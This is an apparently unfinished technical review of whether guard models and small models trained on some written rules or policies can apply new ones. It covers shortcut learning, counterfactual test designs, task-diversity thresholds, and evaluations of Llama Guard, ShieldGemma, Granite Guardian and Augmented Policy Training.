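# Does learning to follow some written policies carry over to new ones?

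## What it means to follow a rule not seen in training

The same photograph of an unclothed body in an anatomy lesson is acceptable on a site for medical education but not on one for young families. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, therefore treat acceptability as a relation between an image and the policy in force. Whether a social media post, a chatbot's answer, or a refund paid out by an automated agent is acceptable also depends on the policy.

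A policy here means a written set of one or more rules that states what is allowed, required or forbidden. AI systems increasingly have to make judgments based on a policy they are given. Many of these systems are guard models, classifiers that check requests, answers, images or an agent's actions for violations. Developers can train a guard model on some policies, but the businesses that use it write others and keep revising them. So it matters whether a model trained on some policies can apply one that was not in its training. This is hard to test because a model can often reach the right verdict without using the policy.

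Policies vary a lot in size. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), laid out as instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a guard model for business rules, and their policies range from one rule to about a hundred.

### Judging with and without the policy

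An ordinary safety classifier computes its verdict *y* from the case *x* alone: *y = g(x)*. Its developers label thousands of examples according to some policy and train the model on the labels, but the classifier, in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "never actually sees the safety policy". A policy-conditioned model receives the policy *p* along with the case each time someone uses it: *y = f(p, x)*. A gaming forum can supply a rule about posts on cheating, and a review site can supply one about fake reviews, without retraining the model. However, OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still be more accurate than its own policy-conditioned model.

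A policy-conditioned model takes both a policy *p* and a case *x* as input, but it may ignore the policy. If *f(p, x) = g(x)* for every policy, the model behaves exactly like the ordinary classifier. Rule reading is a stronger property, which requires the verdict to depend on the content of the supplied rule as well as on the case, and to change when the rule changes in a way that matters for that case.

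A model that doesn't apply the written rule usually relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training. The standard example is alarming words in the case. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, point out that vague policies encourage shortcuts. A model can enforce a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" using general cultural associations about what is offensive. Those associations are no longer enough if the policy defines violence in an unusual way and lists an odd selection of groups.

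### Where the rules are kept

A model can get rules from its input, as above, or from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy in the prompt, while its main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies during training. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (Xu, 2026) gives the practical reasons for training rules into the weights: rules in every prompt take up space and slow the model down, and sometimes the model has to work without them.

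Transfer means something different depending on whether the rules are in the model's input or its weights. When the rules are in the input, the model is given a new text without changing its weights, and the test is whether its verdicts follow that text. When the rules are in the weights, there is no new text. The test is whether the model can apply a learned rule in situations the practice questions didn't cover, or whether training on some parts of a document changes its behaviour on matters the training left out.

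Xu shows that a test can easily miss the difference between using a rule in practised ways and using it in new ones. In the experiment, a small language model learned two invented rules about a fictional battery from practice questions about a single period of constant current. One version trained on solutions the model had written using only the rule sheet; the other trained on solutions it had written using the rule sheet and a worked solution. Both versions then answered questions without the sheet. Both scored 87.5% on practice-type questions with new numbers. On questions that applied the same rule over two periods in a row, the first version scored 58.3% and the second 23.6%.

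### Five kinds of novelty

"Unseen policy" can mean very different things. If every training policy on refunds capped them at $300, a test policy could be new in at least five ways, listed here roughly by how far they are from the training policies.

1. New wording or order. "Refunds must not exceed $300" becomes "agents may return up to $300", or the rule moves from first place in the list to ninth. The right verdicts stay the same. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, produce variants of this type by shuffling rules and renaming their identifiers.
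2. New combinations of known rules. Training had the refund cap in some policies and a ban on promising delivery dates in others, and the test policy has both. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a strict definition: training contains every part and every way of joining parts, and only the joined result is new. A model that has practised "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" might then get "jump twice and turn left".
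3. Changed thresholds, exceptions or categories. The cap falls to $250, or no longer covers damaged goods. Small edits can matter a great deal here. As Feng and colleagues note, a ban on attempting an operation and a ban on completing it give different verdicts on the same failed attempt.
4. Reversed permissions. The test policy allows what the training policies forbade, or the other way round.
5. A new domain. The test policy concerns aircraft maintenance, say, and no training policy did.

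A reversal is further from training than a threshold change, even though it may alter only one word, because distance here means how far the right answers have moved from the ones rewarded in training. Suppose a model has learned the old $300 cap on refunds and ignores the text. If the cap drops to $250, the model is wrong only on refunds between $250 and $300. If the cap becomes a minimum, it is wrong on every refund except one of exactly $300.

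Experiments with artificial puzzles give some support for the lower part of this order. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, trained a very small model on Sudoku-like grids, with a symbolic description of the extra rules beside each grid. It solved 98.5% of puzzles with new combinations of trained rules, but 67.6% when the combination included rules that had never appeared in the same training puzzle. On new rules whose components had never occurred together, it solved 34.6%, while a model given no description solved 52.1%. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with accuracy as high on new pairings of familiar components as on familiar pairings, but lower when one property of a rule's form changed.

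The order is less certain at the top. A rule from a new domain may be easy to follow if it forbids something that already sounds bad, and a large language model was probably trained on text about aircraft maintenance long before it was trained on policies. A reversed refund rule could well be harder for it than a new rule about aircraft maintenance.

A count of policies can also overstate how many different rules they contain. Hoover and colleagues made 40,000 distinct training policies by combining and paraphrasing about 5,000 rules. Test policies made from the same rules would have been new in only the first two senses. The researchers instead wrote separate rules for the test.

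### A worked example

Refunds are a realistic example, since Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Suppose rule A requires refunds of at most $300, rule B requires refunds of at least $300, and there are two cases, a refund of $200 and a refund of $400.

| | Refund of $200 | Refund of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: at most $300 | complies | violates |
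| Rule B: at least $300 | violates | complies |

A model that receives only the rule has to give the same verdict across a row. Each row contains one compliant case and one violation, so the model always gets two of the four verdicts right. A model that receives only the case has to give the same verdict down a column, and it also always gets two right. Random guessing gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

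A model that uses both the rule and the case still cannot judge all four cells correctly if it only adds a separate score for each. Suppose it gives the rule a score *r* and the case a score *c*, and reports a violation when *r + c* exceeds some limit *t*. To get the two violations right, it needs *r*(A) + *c*(400) > *t* and *r*(B) + *c*(200) > *t*, so the four scores must sum to more than 2*t*. To get the two compliant cells right, it needs *r*(A) + *c*(200) ≤ *t* and *r*(B) + *c*(400) ≤ *t*, so the same four scores must sum to at most 2*t*. These requirements contradict each other, so the model can get three cells right but not all four. To get all four right, it must use the rule to decide how the amount affects the verdict.

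### How a shortcut survives training and testing

Most models in this literature learn by one or both of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given correct outputs. For a policy *p*, a case *x* and a correct verdict *y*, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log *P*(*y* | *p*, *x*), which is small when the model assigns the correct verdict a high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own outputs and receives rewards for good ones. Feng and colleagues, for instance, sample eight responses to each input, score them, and compute for each response

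advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about verdicts from that input.

Neither method, as described, rewards the use of the rule itself. If every training policy caps refunds near $300, a model can get the same low loss and high reward by flagging large refunds as by using the written policy. Developers can prevent this with counterfactual pairs, two examples that share a case but have different policies and opposite correct verdicts. A model that uses only the case must give both examples the same probability of violation. Its best choice is one half, which gives an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69, however long training lasts. Chakrabarti and colleagues built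 their training set around contradictions of this sort. Even with these pairs, a model might predict the verdict from the rule's wording alone.

An ordinary test can also miss the shortcut, even when all its policies are new. For example, a test of 100 items might have 90 with caps at amounts between $250 and $350 that training never used, and ten with minimums in the same range. Within each group, half the refunds are $200 and half are $400. A model that flags every $400 refund without using the policy gets all the cap items right and all the minimum items wrong, so its accuracy is 90%.

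The two other common measures, F1 and AUROC, are no lower. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that are flagged). The model flags 45 of the 50 violations and 5 compliant cases, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random violation a higher score than a random compliant case, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. If the model's score is the size of the refund, its AUROC is also 0.90.

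F1 can also make a model that flags everything look better than it is. On a test that is half violations, such a model has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. One general-purpose vision model in Song and colleagues' comparison scores close to this, with 50.0% accuracy and an F1 of 65.9%.

### Three checks

Since a good score on unseen policies is compatible with ignoring them, researchers intervene on the rule directly.

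The simplest way to test whether a model uses a rule is to delete the rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) do this in two ways in *LPG*. Removing the whole policy shows whether the model needs a policy at all, but a drop in accuracy may only mean that it answers "safe" whenever the policy is missing. Removing only the violated rule is more informative, because the correct verdict becomes "complies" and a model that reads the rules should change its answer. The result is also ambiguous if accuracy doesn't drop. A model might read the rule when it has one and judge by the size of the refund when it doesn't, and both habits would score equally well on a test where every rule is a refund cap.

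Reversing the rule removes that ambiguity. If rule B replaces rule A and the case stays the same, a model that flags large refunds goes from entirely right to entirely wrong. But if the tester uses only the $400 refund, "at most" always goes with a violation and "at least" never does, so a model could pass by detecting the phrase and ignoring the amount. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, raise this objection to an earlier test of their own.

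They address this by pairing each of two rules with each of two cases, as in the refund table, so that neither the rule nor the case predicts the verdict alone. They then measure how often a model gets all four cells right. Their rules are harder than A and B. For example, one bank rule sets a limit of $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and its partner swaps the limits. Both cases have a balance of $2,500. *NaturalBench* (2024), an earlier test of models that answer questions about images, uses a similar design. It pairs two questions with two images and alternates the answers, so a model that doesn't use the images cannot beat chance.

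Passing a crossed test, in which two rules are each applied to the same two cases, shows that a model combines the rule with the case. It doesn't by itself show transfer, because a model that had met both rules in training could have memorised all four answers. Showing transfer also requires rules that weren't in training, and success on rules with new thresholds is weak evidence that the model can follow rules in new domains.

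All three checks require rules in a text that the experimenter can edit. When the rules are in the weights instead of the prompt, the closest equivalent is to train a second model on the opposite rule and compare the two models.

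## Small artificial rule systems: how many different rules must training contain?

To show that a model can apply an unfamiliar rule, an experimenter has to know which rules its training data contained. Nobody knows this for large language models, so several groups have trained small models on invented rules, which they can count, hold out of training and vary one at a time.

Search and replace is about the simplest artificial rule system. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton gave a model a rule *x* → *y* and a string of letters. The model had to replace the leftmost *x* in the string with *y*, or copy the string unchanged if it didn't contain *x*. The top line of the table comes from their follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), and the other lines apply different rules to the same string.

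| Rule | *caaba* becomes |
|---|---|
| *aa* → *bac* | *cbacba* |
| *ab* → *c* | *caca* |
| *bb* → *a* | *caaba* (no match) |

For the top line, the model has to find *aa* at the second and third letters, copy the *c* before it, write *bac*, and copy the *ba* after it. It can learn a general procedure of searching for whatever is to the left of the arrow, or it can treat each rule as a label and learn a separate response to each one. Both methods give correct answers on the training rules, but only the general procedure works on a new rule.

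The number of different rules determined which of these the models learned. The researchers fixed the training set at a million examples, varied the number of rules, and tested each model on 100,000 examples with unseen rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even though each rule had more than 3,000 examples. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came sharply at around 400 rules, a tiny fraction of the about 309 million possible rules that replace one three-letter string with another.

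The failures could easily look like partial success. When some of the training rules didn't apply to their strings, models trained on few rules learned to return every string unchanged, so they were right whenever a rule didn't apply. Similarly, a guard model that answered "complies" for every unfamiliar rule would be right on all the compliant cases but catch no violations.

### Why memorising wins when rules are few

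A model has to learn a general procedure only once, however many rules there are, but it has to learn a separate habit for each rule. With 100 rules and a million examples, each rule appears in 10,000 examples, so the model can practice each habit and use it many times. If every example has a new rule, a habit learned on one example doesn't help with the next, and only a procedure that works from the rule itself reduces the loss.

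In string rewriting, the two solutions can score equally well in training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) shows that memorising can also score strictly better in training. Each task in the paper is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The model sees up to 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* = *w*·*x* plus some noise, and predicts the next *y*. The input doesn't state the rule, so the model must infer it from the pairs, which is called in-context learning.

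If training contained only *M* different lists, the best predictor for those tasks memorises the lists. It compares the pairs with each stored list and averages the lists, weighting each in proportion to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the list's total squared error on the pairs and σ² is the noise variance, here 0.25. If two stored lists have errors of 1 and 3, their weights are proportional to e⁻² and e⁻⁶, so the better-fitting list gets 98% of the total. This predictor identifies a familiar task very quickly, but if the true list isn't stored, it can only answer with a blend of the lists that are. Ridge regression, a standard method that estimates *w* directly from the pairs, does worse on the training tasks but much better on new ones.

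With up to about 64 training tasks, the models closely matched the memorising predictor. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of adding more examples per task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, a point Raventós and colleagues call the task-diversity threshold. Below it, more examples made a model more like the memorising predictor. Above it, more examples made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss.

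The threshold varies with the setup. In a smaller model it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

Later work mostly confirms the threshold but makes it look less fixed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Memorising fits better but gets more complex with every task. Their account predicted model behaviour closely in three settings. It also implies that, at middling diversity, models first generalise and then go back to memorising as training continues, and that the time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues, however, had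 trained their small model four times as long and found that the threshold did not move. Perhaps models above the threshold would also return to memorising, but only after longer training than anyone has tried, in which case the threshold partly reflects when training stopped.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds in the number of training tasks. The first depends on whether the model memorises the tasks before it forms a general solution. More tasks slow memorising, while the general solution takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are. The second threshold is probably a limit on capacity, since a model can store and retrieve only so many tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same split in a simplified model that its theory can describe. The error on new tasks rises during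 training when there are few training tasks and falls throughout when there are many.

### A new rule sheet for every example

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) takes rule variety to an extreme by changing the rules of a small grid game every time it is played. Before each game, the agent receives a document listing which monsters belong to which team and which weapons beat which elements, along with a goal such as defeating the Order of the Forest. In one game, goblins belong to that team and "fanatical" weapons beat fire monsters, so the agent must pick up the fanatical sword and attack the fire goblin while avoiding a poison bat from another team. There are more than two million possible assignments of monsters to teams and weapons to elements, and the training and test games shared none.

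On the simplest version, the best design won 84% of training games and 83% of games with new assignments. Designs that linked the text and the board less closely won 49% of both. Agents with these weaker designs often picked up a weapon at random and then attacked the correct monster, so they used the part of the document about teams and ignored the part about weapons. Equal scores on old and new rules can therefore mean that a model ignores the same part of the rules in both.

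The full version had larger grids, moving monsters and more varied sentences. Agents trained on it won 61% of training games and 43% of new ones, though results varied widely between runs. Human players won consistently. The agents did not learn to read the documents reliably, even with millions of possible documents.

Lake and Baroni (2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*) trained a model on 100,000 small artificial grammars. In one, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, and "fep" means to repeat the previous item three times, so "dax fep" gives three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" gives a blue circle, then a red one. Each training episode had its own grammar, which the model had to infer from 14 worked examples before answering ten queries. This method is called meta-learning because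 the model practices on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones.

The best run got every query right on a grammar kept out of training when it gave its top answer. With sampled answers instead, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human participants' 80.7%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect in meta-learned networks, which correctly combined colours and animals that had not appeared together in the study examples.

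Lake and Baroni also isolated the effect of changing the rules during training. In SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands into actions, one test gives a single training example of "jump" and then asks for commands like "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer, the standard neural network design for language, got 99.27% of these wrong. The same basic design got only 0.22% wrong when the meanings of words changed between training episodes, so that memorising a fixed meaning didn't help. But the network trained this way failed on every command that needed a longer output than any in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its particular items are new.

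### Shortcuts that survive new rules

Changing the rules every time prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still use other shortcuts, as a dispute over rules written in English shows.

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated puzzles with up to 16 facts and nine rules each. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, then "Bob is green" is true. No set of facts and rules appeared in both training and test. A language model trained on these puzzles answered 99% of the test questions correctly. A model trained on chains of up to three steps was 97.6% accurate on five-step chains, but one trained on chains of up to two steps was only 71.1% accurate on three-step chains.

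Another test removed sentences one at a time from puzzles whose answer was "true". Removing a sentence that the proof needed changed the model's answer to "false" 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, the model kept a conclusion that no longer followed. Removing an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged more than 99% of the time, so the model mostly depended on the right rules.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a model can score well on new puzzles without reasoning. They generated similar puzzles in two ways. One method draws rules at random and then works out which statements are true. The other first decides which statements are true and then draws rules to fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space, and the logic is the same for both. A model trained on the rules-first puzzles solved 95.5% of six-step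 problems generated by the same method but 57.3% of those generated by the other, where guessing gives 50%. When a model was trained on both kinds, its accuracy on six-step problems still fell to 55.2% after a slight change to how the puzzles were generated. The researchers showed that the network was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

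One cause was the number of rules. The more rules a puzzle contains, the more statements can be proved from it. The answer was "true" for about half of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for most puzzles, accuracy on six-step problems from the other generator rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They could not remove every such cue. For some puzzles, three simple counts together predicted the answer 99.1% of the time.

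This is a serious objection to the 99% score, but it doesn't explain the deletion results. Deleting a needed rule and deleting an irrelevant one change the number of rules equally, yet only deleting the needed one usually changed the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues' rules-first model was also 96% accurate on three-step problems from the other generator. The two groups used different models and puzzles, so their results can't be firmly reconciled. The most likely explanation is that such models follow short chains of rules fairly well and rely more on cues as the chains get longer.

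The practical worry in training on written policies is that length, number of clauses or typical phrasing may predict the verdict in every policy, however many there are.

### Rules outside the training range

A model trained on many similar rules can still fail on rules of a different kind. Zhang, Wang and Charton trained some of their string models only on patterned rules, such as those with strings like *aaabbbccc*, in which each letter appears three times. These models could apply new rules with the same pattern, but their accuracy was always zero on rules with less repetition. Training on a mixture of three kinds of pattern carried over to ordinary strings when it included more than 500 rules.

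Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured breadth more precisely. They returned to predicting *y* from pairs, but treated each hidden list, now of ten numbers, as a direction in space. They picked one central direction and drew the training tasks from within a chosen angle of it. When that angle was below about 120°, the model solved new tasks inside the range but did badly outside it. Above 120°, it did about equally well in every direction, including those it had never seen. With noisy data, this change happened at around 135°. They also trained a further 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, and found that number and breadth both matter. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them, and models trained on many tasks from a narrow range succeeded only inside that range.

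In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the central one. The rest are nearly opposite it, and the right answers there have roughly the opposite sign, so they are the closest thing in this experiment to a reversed policy. The models handled them fully only when training included many tasks more than 90° from the centre, which were already partly reversed. The geometry shouldn't be over-interpreted, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model trained only on prohibitions will cope with a permission.

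Results on arithmetic also suggest that tests only slightly outside the training range can mislead. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses addition because longer numbers make the problem larger without changing the rule. Models were close to perfect on numbers about as long as those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The paper argues that when a test differs only slightly from training, a model that merely tolerates small shifts can look as if it follows the rule.

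### New combinations of known rules

The fraction of rules that training must contain can be smallest when the rules are combinations of the same operations. For example, five steps with ten possible operations at each make 100,000 possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for *T* steps and *D* operations per step, *D* ln(100*DT*) randomly chosen training tasks can be enough, which is 86 in this example. A learner that treats each step separately needs to see every operation at every step, but not every sequence of operations. The proof assumes plenty of examples of each task, and it shows that such a learner exists but not that ordinary training will find it.

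Their experiments suggest that learning some rules sometimes carries over to new ones, if the model writes out its steps. In one task, the model saw examples instead of a stated rule and had to report whether two secret positions in a ten-digit binary string held different digits. There are 45 such pairs of positions. Without intermediate steps, models did only slightly better than chance on unseen pairs, however many pairs they had trained on. When they first wrote down the digit at one position and then the result of comparing it with the other, they became nearly perfect. The choice of training tasks also mattered. If an adversary chose them, a model could train on almost all the combinations and still fail on the rest.

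Chaining operations seems harder than combining them in other ways. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) compares chains of learned functions with weighted averages and products, and attributes the extra difficulty to the earlier function changing the inputs that the later one receives.

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills that it has only practised separately. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), models fine-tuned only on single steps solved at most 1% of two-step problems in 64 attempts, even with reinforcement learning. Including some two-step examples in fine-tuning raised this to 20.4%, and reinforcement learning then added 2.1 percentage points. This last gain disappeared with 512 attempts per problem, which suggests that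 reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

Other results fit this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models progress from two-part problems to longer chains if fine-tuning had included two-part examples, and otherwise gave no improvement. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used four-step chains drawn from 21 string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on held-out problems, while a warm-up on combined examples reached about 40%, which reinforcement learning then raised to about 50%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports large gains from reinforcement learning on unseen combinations after fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* is more favourable to reinforcement learning, reporting that fine-tuned models overfit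 the combinations that were common in training and that rewarding correct final outputs reduced this. These results conflict less than they seem to, because making correct answers more frequent can help a lot when the model already produces them occasionally.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports the most optimistic result. Small transformers were trained on a rule that sets each cell in a grid to 1 if an odd number of cells in its neighbourhood are 1, and to 0 otherwise. The experimenters withheld the answer for one neighbourhood pattern wherever it occurred, and the models could still recover it. They had to use the structure of the rule, because changing any single cell flips odd to even, so copying the most similar patterns would give the wrong value. But training covered the rest of the rule, so this is far from a test on a new rule.

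### From symbols to sentences

A model can learn to apply new rules in one style of writing and still lose much of that ability when the style changes. Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite their puzzles in more natural English, so that "Alan is young" might become "Alan is on the young side". The best model trained on the original wording scored 66.6% on the rewritten puzzles. A model scored 98.8% after training on other rewritten puzzles.

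Pretrained language models also need variety in training. Zhang, Wang and Charton fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement. When trained on few different instructions, it was correct only when nothing needed replacing. In *Only-IF*, they fine-tuned another language model on algebraic rules such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*), always using 50,000 examples in total. Training on more rules, with fewer examples of each, improved its accuracy on unseen rules.

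We can't infer from these numbers how many written policies are enough. The threshold was around 400 in one system and above 16,000 in another, and in regression it varied with model size and task difficulty. The number of distinct policies is also uncertain, because differently worded policies can contain the same rules. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that a high score from a large language model may mean that the "new" combinations were already in its pretraining data.

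The artificial tasks also leave out two difficulties of real policies. The rules in these tasks have exact meanings, so they don't test whether a model would apply a word like "harassment" as the policy defines it. And strings like *caaba* have no moral associations, so a model can rewrite them without overriding a prior sense of what sounds bad.

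## Safety classifiers trained on one list of harms and given another

Several widely used guard models take a list of harms as input, but their developers trained them on only one list. When a business replaces that list with its own, the model may follow the new definitions, or it may keep flagging whatever counted as harmful in training.

### A list that users can edit

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on prompts that each contained a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The training list had six categories, including criminal planning, self-harm, and violence and hate.

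There were good reasons to expect the model to follow a different list. Language models fine-tuned on instructions can often follow new instructions. Inan and colleagues also varied the list during training. In some examples they deleted categories that the conversation didn't violate, and in others they deleted every violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model couldn't memorise which code belonged to which harm.

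Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) puts one harm definition in each prompt, and the model answers yes or no. To check an item against a whole list, the user runs the model once per category and flags the item if any answer is yes. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar template, designed to accept risk definitions that were absent from training.

The early evidence that editing the list worked was weak. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 items labelled under OpenAI's moderation categories, which divide up harms differently from the list the model was trained on. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Replacing the training list in the prompt with OpenAI's list raised the score only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples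 per category raised it to 0.872. The two lists overlap so much that a model could ignore the list in its prompt and still do well.

### Guards compared with the models they came from

A guard may do badly on a new policy because its training was too narrow or because the policy is hard. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was built from to separate these explanations. This comparison would have revealed little in 2023, when the original Llama 2 couldn't produce answers in Llama Guard's format, but later general-purpose models can do the task from a prompt.

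The study, carried out mainly at Bloomberg, treats the MLCommons taxonomy as the seen policy. The taxonomy is a widely used industry list of hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Two test sets, Aegis 2.0 and AILuminate, represent it, and a third, Do-Not-Answer, mixes familiar and new categories. The unseen policy covers financial services and has eight categories, with 2,333 test items. Some categories, such as financial services misconduct and financial services impartiality, are specific to finance. Others, such as defamation and personal information, closely resemble MLCommons categories, so the policy is only partly new.

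"Seen" is also a loose description for some of the guards. ShieldGemma's developers, for example, trained it on six harm types of their own.

The table gives F1 scores, with the guard first and its general counterpart second. The "1B" or "8B" in a name is the number of weights in billions. The verdict columns show how well a model separates safe from unsafe items, and the last column shows how well it names the right categories for the unsafe ones.

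| Guard / general model | Aegis 2.0, verdict | Financial, verdict | Financial, category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B / Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B / Gemma-2-2B | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma-9B / Gemma-2-9B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
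| Granite-Guardian-8B / Granite-8B | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.43 |

The general model does better on the financial verdicts in four of the five pairs. The 9B Gemma pair is the clearest case, because the two models tie on Aegis and differ by 0.10 on the financial set. The paper's introduction mentions a fall of more than 24 points between seen and unseen policies, but the largest fall in the table of verdicts is 19 points, for ShieldGemma-2B.

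The guards generally flag fewer items, which might explain part of the difference. But flagging fewer items should raise precision, and on the financial set it often doesn't. Llama-Guard-3-8B has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.55, while its general counterpart has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.83. ShieldGemma-9B is worse than Gemma on both measures. Safety training seems to have made these guards worse at judging financial items.

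On the category scores, however, the guard model does better in four of the five pairs, so safety training can't simply have destroyed the ability to use new definitions. ShieldGemma may have an advantage because it checks one definition at a time, while the general models have to pick codes from a full list.

Granite Guardian is the exception. It has the best verdicts of any guard on the financial set, but its category precision is 0.15 and its recall 0.73. It names about five categories, from a list of eight, for every one that applies, so it detects that something is wrong with an item without distinguishing which rule the item breaks.

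A guard's performance in finance also depends heavily on the test. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guards in eight domains, using items generated from real policy documents. On its finance items, the smaller Granite Guardian scored an F1 of 0.90. ShieldGemma-9B scored 0.02, compared with 0.70 in Liu and colleagues' study. Different items or instructions could explain this gap, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the policy text.

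### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues suspected that guards memorise patterns tied to the training list, because the list hardly changes from one example to the next. Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training, makes one altered copy of each training example. They started with 24,096 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built at Nvidia, all judged under the same 12 categories. The procedure depends on the original verdict:

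1. If the prompt is a violation, delete between one and five categories at random, but keep at least one that the prompt violates. Renumber the remaining categories and update the code in the answer. This produced 12,206 copies.
2. If the prompt is safe, ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to change the policy so that the prompt violates it. The model either rewrites the closest existing category (2,964 copies) or adds a thirteenth (4,788 copies). The correct answer becomes "unsafe", with the code of the changed category.
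3. If the prompt is too ordinary for any sensible rule to forbid, delete categories at random and keep the answer "safe". This produced 4,138 copies.
4. Fine-tune the model on the originals and the copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

One of the paper's examples is a request for a list of "perverse words to call someone". The request is safe under the original policy because the harassment category doesn't cover lists of insults. Claude adds a clause that covers them. The table shows both this edit and what deletion would do to the same request, but each prompt in the training data gets only one of the two changes.

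| Policy | Position of harassment | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original 12 categories | S10 | safe |
| Sexual content and weapons deleted | S8 | safe |
| Harassment extended to lists of insults | S10 | unsafe, S10 |

If the request had violated the harassment category from the start, deleting the same two categories would have changed the answer from "unsafe, S10" to "unsafe, S8". In a real example from the paper, a question about injecting drugs, the code for controlled substances changes from S5 to S3.

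Editing teaches the model more than deletion does. Each edited copy forms a counterfactual pair with its original, and these pairs make up about a third of the training examples. Deleting categories here changes only the category code, not the verdict. Llama Guard's original training went further with deletion, sometimes removing every violated category and relabelling the example "safe".

All the edits in Augmented Policy Training make a policy stricter. Liu and colleagues explain that a harmful prompt may violate several categories at once, so changing the policy to permit it would take several careful edits that are hard to automate. As a result, the training never includes an alarming prompt that the model should accept because the policy allows it.

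### Why deletion and editing work better together

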